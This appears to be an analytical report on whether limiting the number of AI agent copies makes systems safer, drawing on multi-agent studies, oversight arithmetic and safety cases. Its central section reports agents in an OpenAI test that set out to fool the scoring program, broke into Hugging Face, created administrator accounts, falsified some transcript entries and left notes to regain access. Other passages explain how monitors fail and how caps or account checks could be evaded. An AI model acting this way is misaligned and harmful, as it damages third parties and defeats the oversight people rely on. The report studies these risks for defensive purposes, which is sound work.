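The everyday tasks could split at an average of 2.8 links, into nearly four parts, and the score was highest with four agents. That fits the explanation well, although the differences of a point or two on the research reports may be noise.

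The gain on everyday tasks is large, probably because each agent had less irrelevant text in its context. It did not come from reading more, since the four agents together read slightly less than the single agent. It probably didn't come from working in parallel either, because a parent in this system pauses while its child works. If less irrelevant text is the reason, several agents can do better than one even when only one of them works at a time, and a concurrency cap would do little to prevent that gain.

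Yuan and colleagues did not test whether a single agent with several attempts would have caught up. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, came closer to testing this in September 2026. Understanding AI reports that they gave single agents plenty of time and resources, and that teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. This is the most direct evidence that a group can succeed where one agent fails, but it rests on a few examples.

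A group can also succeed because each member knows something that the others don't. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes an experiment in which researchers at the technology company NTT Research and at Harvard University had agents guess a national flag when each could see only part of it. The agents exchanged guesses until at least 85% of them agreed for three rounds in a row, or until they ran out of steps. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. However, the researchers designed the game to require a group, and an agent that could see the whole flag might not need help.

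A larger group achieved very little in a trial in the video game Minecraft. Researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and at Olam Labs gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of them on the first night. The agents then abandoned many of their ambitious projects and became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

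The article gives no result for a smaller group, so the trial doesn't show that 50 agents were too many. Five might have done no better against the zombies. In a separate contest between ten GPT agents and ten Claude agents, a faulty tool stopped the players from breaking blocks. Several of the Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible, while the GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, so that what one agent discovered could help the whole group.

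### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known group of agents to work on a single problem ran in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that it can. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize.

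According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

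On average, each agent wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about one message every 20 minutes. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the effort apparently went into separate work. The whole run took 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent running for about a century.

Some doubts about the run concern the proof itself. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean version does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to overturn the result, though it makes the written proof harder to rely on.

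There is also a dispute over credit. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method for the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the result, although the company's proof follows a similar method. The dispute matters for premise 1 because a hint about the right method would have saved the agents a lot of searching, making the run weaker evidence of what 10,000 agents can find unaided.

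How much the number of agents mattered is the most uncertain part. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that OpenAI told reporters the unreleased model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship at the time. OpenAI therefore introduced a stronger model and a larger group of agents at the same time. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit. According to Understanding AI, he said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

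OpenAI had earlier assigned a smaller group of agents to work on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. International Business Times reported that nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, though reports of the number of agents differ. The result cannot be compared with the larger group's because the problem was different and somewhat easier.

If Brown is right, a smaller group would probably have found the proof later, which would make the run an example of speed. But the run did a century of one agent's work in under four days, and nobody would have waited a century for a single agent. In practice, the difference between finding the proof sooner and finding it at all may not matter much.

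### A new scaling law, or steep diminishing returns

Some researchers at OpenAI have called swarms a new scaling law. The phrase refers to the regular improvement in AI systems as companies used more computing power, first to train models and then, from 2024, to let them reason for longer before answering. A swarm is another way to turn computing power into results. On this view, groups of agents will become more useful than they are in 2026 as companies get better at training models to work together.

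Ramez Naam, a futurist and technology writer, argued in October 2026 that the returns diminish too steeply for that. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster. He doubts that they add much ability to solve harder problems, and he ranks the possible patterns by how quickly the benefit of further agents fades:

| Pattern | What it takes to get more |
|---|---|
| Linear | Twice the agents for twice the output |
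| Power law with exponent 0.5 | 4 times the agents for twice the output |
| Power law with exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times the agents for twice the output |
| Logarithmic | 10 times the agents for each further gain of the same size |
| Weaker than logarithmic | 10 times the agents for a gain that shrinks each time |

Naam places hard problems in the last two rows, based on what he considers the clearest evidence from larger teams. He contrasts this with forecasts in which AI systems improve AI research faster and faster. In one such model, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research effort makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's λ of 0.5 to 0.7, doubling the number of agents would multiply output by only 1.4 to 1.6.

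Naam also points to OpenAI's own research, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. But a rise in tokens is not the same as a rise in agents, and experiments also need hardware and time that more tokens don't provide.

Naam's case has some weak points. Many of the tests behind such curves have a maximum score, so the gains must shrink as a group nears it, even if the group could go on to harder problems. Naam also extends his comparison from 100 agents to a billion, which is ten million times as many. As the earlier table shows, formulas that nearly agree at 100 agents can differ widely at 10,000. He acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and that the returns may change.

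The two views conflict less than they first appear to. The established scaling laws also have diminishing returns, and companies kept spending because each increase still brought some gain. The views differ on how steeply returns decline and whether there is a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related question about how quickly technology will improve people's ability to use large amounts of research effort at once in automated research. A good test would run one model in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies, first with the same total number of tokens for each group and then with the same amount of time.

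Speed can also turn into ability if a swarm runs experiments on how to make AI better, because the results improve the next model, though not the swarm's own members. Brown doesn't expect this to speed up AI research a hundredfold in the near future, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, wonders how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving anyway.

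Naam's conclusion is only partly reassuring for safety, because plenty of harmful work needs no breakthrough. For example, someone who wants to defraud a million people needs an agent that can write a convincing message, and many copies of it.

### Where institutions count heads

In an online poll, each account has one vote, however good the voter's reasons are. Suppose 10,000 people vote and 4,500 of them favour a proposal. Someone who adds 1,001 fake accounts that vote in favour can pass it by 5,501 to 5,500. The last fake vote counts as much as the first, and the agents casting these votes don't have to be intelligent.

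Other institutions count support less directly. If an official tallies public comments on a planned rule, each fake comment counts as much as one from a citizen. An official who reads the comments for new arguments learns nothing from the thousandth version of the same point, but still has to spend time reading them all. Social media platforms rank posts partly by how many people seem to like them, and readers judge what is normal by what others seem to think.

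*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how one operator could run thousands of AI personas on online platforms. Each persona would keep its own identity and memory, vary its tone, and adapt to the replies it gets, while working towards the same aim as the others. Together, they could make an opinion look like the majority view across groups that otherwise have little contact. Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time, which a varied swarm can avoid.

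Agreement is informative when people form their opinions independently. If 1,000 people each estimate the weight of an ox, their errors partly cancel out and the average can be very good. But 1,000 estimates from one operator contain no more information than one, and a reader who believes they are independent will trust them far too much.

AI systems can make the same mistake when they learn from text on the web. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of rarely visited domains. They infer that the network is aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training language models.

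The article is a policy analysis by 22 researchers, who present the main harms it describes as conditional. They also mention contrary evidence from 2016, when Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence American Twitter users. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation, and that AI could remove their limits on cost and speed. This is plausible, but posting more messages wouldn't by itself reach more people. People may also move to smaller groups or rely more on outlets they trust.

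A cap on agents does little here because the platform counts accounts, not agents. If an account posts five times a day and each post takes an agent one minute, a single agent can run 288 accounts in turn, using a stored file for each persona's history. A cap of three concurrent agents would allow 864 accounts. Limiting this kind of influence requires limiting accounts, for example by checking that a different person is behind each one. Such checks create problems for the many people who lack identity documents and for dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

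### Which effects the evidence supports

| Evidence | Number of agents | Effect it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 | 1, 10, 30 and 100 | Speed, with most of the gain in quality by 10 agents |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 to 6 | Success on tasks that split cleanly, up to about 4 agents |
| Microsoft and Berkeley tests | Single agents and teams | Success, on a few tasks |
| Flag game | Best result at 16 | Success when each agent sees only a part |
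| Minecraft trial | 50, with no smaller group | None |
| Navier–Stokes run | About 10,000, with no smaller group | Speed, if Brown is right |
| Schroeder and colleagues | No experiment | Weight where heads count, by argument |

Premise 1 therefore holds best for harm that consists of many separate acts, where halving the number of agents roughly halves the harm. For a single hard problem, cutting the number of agents from 10,000 to 100 might do little more than slow an attacker down. On present evidence, a cap would have to be around 10 or lower to make much difference to whether the attacker ever succeeds.

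## Why the number matters: oversight and shared failures

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (September 2026), Tom Davenport, who writes on how companies use technology, claims that one person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. This claimed limit on attention supports premise 2 of the argument for limits, that supervision does not grow in step with the number of agents. How well the claim holds depends on how often an agent needs a person's attention and for how long.

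### How many agents one person can serve

If each agent needs *k* decisions an hour and each decision takes a person *t* minutes, every agent uses up *k* × *t* minutes of that person's hour. One person can therefore serve

agents per person = 60 ÷ (k × t)

An agent that works on a company's code might ask for permission four times an hour, and a person might need three minutes to read and answer each request. Each agent then takes up 12 minutes of a person's time every hour, so one person can serve five agents, and a company running 200 needs 40 people. If a new model does the same work twice as fast, each agent asks eight times an hour and one person can serve only 2.5 agents. The same 40 people can then answer only half the requests from the 200 agents.

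In these terms, Davenport's limit implies that each agent takes more than six minutes of a person's time an hour. That is plausible for demanding work, but the figure depends on the work. If each agent needs one two-minute decision in an eight-hour day, one person can supervise 240 agents.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive one after another without gaps or queues. If they instead arrive at random, each takes three minutes to handle, and the agents keep working in the meantime, a person who is busy 70% of the time gets to a request after 3.5 minutes on average. If the person is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 28.5 minutes, during which an agent can do a lot.

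The best measurements come from older kinds of machines. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets. With 16, they performed clearly worse and understood the situation clearly less well. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11, and suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% limit, the person in the example could serve three agents instead of five.

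The limit in these results is similar to Davenport's, but a missile operator can see most of what matters on a map. Someone checking a coding agent's work has to read it, and a million tokens take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An experiment that gave people 5, 10, 20 or 40 software agents to oversee, and hid a few serious errors among the agents' actions, would be better evidence than either figure.

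### Agents that watch other agents

Other agents can do much of the supervision. A monitor is a model that reads what agents do and alerts a person when something looks wrong, so far fewer decisions reach people. If a monitor raises one false alarm per agent every 100 hours, 1,000 agents produce ten alarms an hour. If each alarm takes six minutes, one person can just about handle them. So Premise 2 is wrong if it means one person can never oversee more than a handful of agents.

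A person who relies on a monitor can miss the problems that the monitor misses. If monitors report to other monitors and each layer passes on 90% of the serious problems that reach it, the person hears of 90% with one layer, 81% with two and 73% with three.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how useful such help is and how far people can trust it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them.

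The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Without this help, the investigators could not have done the work in the time they had. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

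The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the reviewed agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that METR would have noticed one.

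OpenAI has more encouraging preliminary results. It ran some transcripts from the incident through the review system it offers customers, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. However, OpenAI was testing its own product on an incident it already understood.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

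A monitor is most useful when it fails at different times from the agents it watches. This is less likely when the monitor and the agents are copies of one model, because copies share the model's faults (premise 3). They run on the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits from training. Their outputs still vary by chance, and they may have read different things. A second copy can therefore often catch a slip, such as a wrong file name, but may well share a false belief.

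Statisticians describe such overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If *n* checkers each give an estimate, and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent checkers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Copies | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
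| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

At a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, 100 copies are equivalent to about two independent checkers, and so are 10,000, because the effective number of checkers cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*.

The effect is similar when monitors only have to raise an alarm. If two monitors each miss 10% of serious problems and their errors are independent, they both miss 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, so the second monitor catches less than half of the problems the first one misses.

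Researchers have measured this overlap mostly between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The 60% figure shows that the errors are far from independent, though it is not a value of *r* for the formula. Copies of a single model probably share more errors.

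In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. The advice is sound, but Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A company that wants a very capable monitor may therefore find few that are really independent of its agents.

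Shared faults can also make many agents fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of going wrong on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten go wrong each day, which a competent team can plan for. If they always fail together, none go wrong on most days, but all 1,000 go wrong about once every 100 days. The average is ten a day in both cases, but an operator who has seen only days without failures may be badly unprepared for the second.

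Shared faults also have an advantage, because testers who find a fault in one copy have found it in all of them, and a single correction can fix every copy. Premise 3 is therefore most worrying for faults that appear only in situations nobody tested.

Copies with the same faults don't always work together. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents in charge of the same code but told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often escalated to extreme measures against one another, including sabotage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes this kind of conflict from failed coordination and from collusion. It also warns that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual", which testing each agent separately could miss. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented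 case of something like this.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit a specified software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service that other agents also used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

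| Agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Launched | Tens of thousands |
| Used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Considered alerting a person | 3 to 6 |
| Alerted a person | None found |

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts come partly from METR's reviewing agents, so they may be inaccurate, especially the smaller ones.

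The agents soon divided the work. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack, other coordinators took over and assigned agents to separate "lanes". To avoid overwriting one another's work, agents named an owner for shared files and let others object before a risky step. These precautions worked unevenly. For example, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a plan, received none and went ahead.

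Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the other agents. For these experiments, coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

Most of this effort went into finding out how to fool the test's scoring program. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days preparing to get around a check that did not exist, and METR describes no agent that talked the others out of it. The 1,200 copies had all read the same paper, and on this point the group did no better than one agent would have.

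Not every agent joined in. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part, and another that vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher. War on the Rocks reports that some refused to join what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking". No source says how many refused. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, so at most about 50 stayed out for any reason.

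The 90% figure reflects selection and imitation as well as shared weights, so it doesn't measure how alike the copies were. Most agents found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, as Anderson points out, and once there they influenced one another. One gave "peers doing it" among its reasons to continue. The refusals do show that copies of a model can reach different conclusions, but a dissenting copy helps human supervisors only if its objection reaches them, and these objections did not.

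### How long it took to notice

The attack was not the first sign that OpenAI's agents were communicating.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees message board activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run, which staff allow to continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down the shared service, and OpenAI investigates |
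| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up the new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI's staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents nine days after the break-in began and more than two months after the first messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. War on the Rocks takes the delay as evidence that agents now coordinate faster than human institutions can understand them.

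This is convincing for the attack itself. On 11 July, the agents took about 11 hours to go from first extracting data from Hugging Face's servers to running their own code there, so a team that took a day to investigate an alert would have been too late. It is less convincing for the weeks before, when OpenAI's staff received and investigated alerts but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages meant. More supervisors per agent might not have changed that. The number of agents even made them easier to detect, because their heavy traffic caused the outage and the investigation in early July.

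OpenAI says its current monitoring, which has a model read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is hard to assess because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what had happened. It wants alerts to go out within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. Such monitoring also relies on accurate records, and METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only as small tests.

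### Whether a smaller group would have done the same

The large number of agents, their ability to communicate, the particular kind of training they had and a badly designed test probably all contributed to the incident. OpenAI's data are most informative about the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and METR says that many tasks in ExploitGym are impossible in the way the agents were told to do them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

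Training, instructions and surrounding software also mattered, and none of these depends on how many agents run. OpenAI thinks that teaching its models to cooperate through a messaging tool led them to look for other agents where no such tool existed. In some training tasks, the research model had earned rewards by probing systems it was not meant to touch. In a later OpenAI test, models were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

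Individual agents had already shown similar behaviour on a smaller scale. In May, a single agent that could not find a file used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it. In the July attack, too, one agent found working credentials and the first way in, and another was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers. The other agents reproduced and extended what these two had done.

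A larger group is more likely to include an agent that makes such a discovery. If each agent has a 1 in 500 chance, the probability is about 4% for a group of 20 and 91% for a group of 1,200. The size of the group also affects whether an agent that looks for others finds any. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the board. At that rate, about one agent in a test of 20 would have looked for others, and no other agent would have been there to answer.

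How much the messages added is less clear. Anderson cites an Anthropic result in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents using the same number of tokens. In a real attack, however, one agent can immediately use what another has just discovered. METR judged that the group reached some results that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of the group's experiments sent back information after the agent running them had been shut down, which is useful only if another agent is there to receive it.

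Operators can restrict communication without reducing the number of agents. If 1,200 agents share one board, 719,400 pairs of agents can exchange messages. Dividing the same agents into 120 isolated groups of ten leaves only 5,400 such pairs, less than 1% as many.

A few dozen of these agents, given the same impossible tasks, might well have tried to break into something, but they would have been much less likely to get as far into Hugging Face. This is a judgement, because detailed analysis covers only one scale of OpenAI's test, and OpenAI has since restricted access to the research model. Researchers could test this judgement with another model in a closed simulation by running 20, 200 and 2,000 agents, with and without a shared message board.

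### What the copies share besides their weights

Agents can affect each other even when they don't run at the same time. Bariach and Law argue in *Noema* magazine (2026) that the safety of AI agents depends on the environment they share as well as on each model. The OpenAI incident supports their argument. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of its internal service, which erased the old messages, but within two days agents had a new board on it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A cap on how many agents run at once would have made little difference, because the notes remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped.

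Anderson adds that a shared environment can make many agents fail at once even if they never exchange a message. If every agent in a company works on the same body of code, misleading text in it can reach them all. He considers such failures less dangerous than deliberate plotting between agents, but thinks AI companies underestimate them. He argues from a few incidents, since nobody has measured how strongly failures spread this way. He also cites one study which found that bad ideas passed directly between agents are currently easy to contain.

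A count of agents doesn't measure this kind of exposure. A thousand agents that each work in a separate, temporary environment may be easier to contain than 50 that all edit the same code. In a cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, none of which would have appeared in a count of running agents.

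## Whether a limit on copies makes a system safer

Premise 4 claims both that operators can enforce a limit on the number of copies and that the number corresponds closely enough to the danger to make the limit worthwhile. A company could prove that it never runs more than 200 agents and still not know whether 200 is a safe number.

### Reasons and safety cases

Premises 1 to 4 give reasons for having caps, so they are a "safety case" in a loose sense, but engineers use the term more strictly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. It contains claims that are either true or false, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,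 Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context, so a safety case for 200 agents that review code would not cover 200 agents that move money.

Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear power write safety cases for systems with fixed specifications and well-understood failures. Lee and colleagues explain that AI fits this practice poorly because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a provider may update the model after someone has approved the case. If an operator chose a cap of 200 copies after testing one model, those tests are weak evidence that the same cap is safe for its successor.

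*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, they would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause one. A cap on copies is a safeguard, so developers who rely on it have to show that the cap holds and that it is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

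OpenAI began to use the formal sense after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover a model's deployment inside or outside the company. By November, however, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which agents use a model.

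### A small case for "at most N"

Only an organisation that controls every agent can claim, for example, that no more than 200 instances of a model run at once on its servers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. When agents from several companies interact in a shared marketplace, no single operator can count or stop them all.

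Copies should be counted at a point every agent has to pass through. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes something close to this in Control Room, a central register of research jobs that OpenAI built and announced in November 2026. Each job requests an identifier when it starts and includes it in every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks whether the job may continue. It denies the request if someone has stopped the job, and denies all requests if Control Room is down. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers often change their own code, while only a few code paths lead to the models.

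Control Room registers jobs, and one job can contain thousands of agents. To cap copies, an operator would have to give each instance its own identifier and limit how many identifiers are valid at once. The case could then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every request for model output passes the register | A map of all engines, and regular searches for others | A forgotten server that holds the weights |
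| Each identifier belongs to one instance | Tests in which two instances try to share one | A program that switches between conversations |
| The register never issues more than 200 | Thousands of simultaneous requests near the limit | A restart that loses the count |
| Engines deny requests without a valid identifier | Drills with the register switched off | Permissions stored from before |
| No agent and no single person can raise the limit | An access list and a permanent log of changes | An administrator account within an agent's reach |

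The second claim is the hardest to support. An engine receives requests, and a program could run a thousand conversations in turn under one identifier. The engine could require each request to continue the previous text, but agents often shorten their context during long tasks, which would break this rule. It is therefore easier for an operator to prove that at most 200 requests are in progress than to prove that at most 200 agents exist.

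Stored permissions are a problem in Control Room too. Engines briefly store recent answers from the register to handle the volume of requests, so a stopped job can go on producing output for up to 35 seconds. If an operator of the capped system stopped 200 instances and immediately started 200 others, as many as 400 could run during that time. Blocking each stopped instance's place for 35 seconds would prevent this.

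Instances can also start outside the register, on a second set of servers or through an account with another provider. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI continuously searches its systems for jobs that bypass Control Room. These searches cannot find an agent that has copied itself onto someone else's machine, so the claim is limited to the company's own servers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that a stopped job's ordinary programs may keep running without the model, so a script that an agent wrote before the stop could still delete files.

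According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's training guidelines say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. An operator could apply a similar rule to a cap on copies, requiring every manager's agreement to raise it but letting any one of them lower it. The guidelines also recommend storing agent transcripts where nobody can alter them, and a log of changes to the cap needs the same protection. In July, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves, so an operator cannot assume that only people will try to change a setting.

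Drills are better evidence that a safeguard works than design documents are. In September, a monitor at OpenAI raised an alert within 15 minutes when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Diario TI reports that staff were unsure whether to stop it and ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room may prevent a repeat, but CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for it.

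### From "at most N" to "safe"

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes four claims. Three are used to establish that a model makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases and that this stays true after release. The other is that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. A case for a cap needs a similar claim, that 200 instances cannot cause unacceptable harm, and counting instances more accurately does not support that claim.

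Suppose each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing severe harm on any day, independently of the others. With 200 agents, the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 52%. A cap of 20 agents lowers it to about 7%, but if the next model is ten times as likely to cause harm, the risk under the same cap is back to about 52%.

The operator would also have to know the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one event per 100,000 days of agent work, an operator needs about 300,000 days of agent work without an event, which would take 200 agents more than four years. The company would have replaced the model long before then. The calculation also leaves out shared faults and cooperation between agents.

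The step from a number to safety therefore needs at least four further claims:

- The worst that one instance can do, with its tools and permissions, is tolerable or very unlikely.
- The same is true of all 200 working together.
- The model, its speed and its permissions stay as they were in the tests.
- Someone can notice a problem and stop it before the harm becomes severe.

A lower N makes the second and fourth claims easier to defend. It does little for the other two.

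### Hard cases for a head count

A cap of one copy would forbid a hundred agents that each write 50 tokens a second but allow a single agent that writes 5,000. Both systems produce 18 million tokens an hour, and if questions to the supervisor rise in proportion to speed, both produce the same number of questions. The single agent would finish a job sooner, because it also speeds up the parts that a group cannot share. It would complete the 100-hour job from the Amdahl example in one hour, while the group would need almost six.

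A program that replaces its agent every minute never exceeds a cap of one, although it runs 1,440 agents in a day. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading its instructions in a harmful way, the chance that at least one does so during the day is 76%. But replacing an agent also discards any bad plan it made, unless it left notes for its successors, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A thousand idle agents write nothing, cost almost nothing and do no harm while they wait, but a single message could wake them all. The danger depends on whether the cap also applies when agents are woken, and Claude Code's cap of 20 does not. Idle agents may also hold passwords and access rights that nobody has withdrawn.

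Counting agents is a poor way to measure danger when their permissions differ. One agent that can delete a company's databases is more dangerous than fifty that can only read public documents, but counting either agents or tokens would rank the fifty as more dangerous. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) includes an interview in which a participant recalled an agent that started several thousand subagents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The account gives few details, but reports of runaway spawning that did damage are rare. A cap would have reduced the number of subagents, but a single subagent with permission to delete the directory could still have deleted it.

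### Other quantities an operator could limit

| Quantity | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | Many separate acts at the same time | Speed, replacement and permissions |
| Tokens or computing power per hour | Speed, and the amount people have to review | A short command that does great damage |
| Permissions | What an agent is able to damage | Agents that combine their access |
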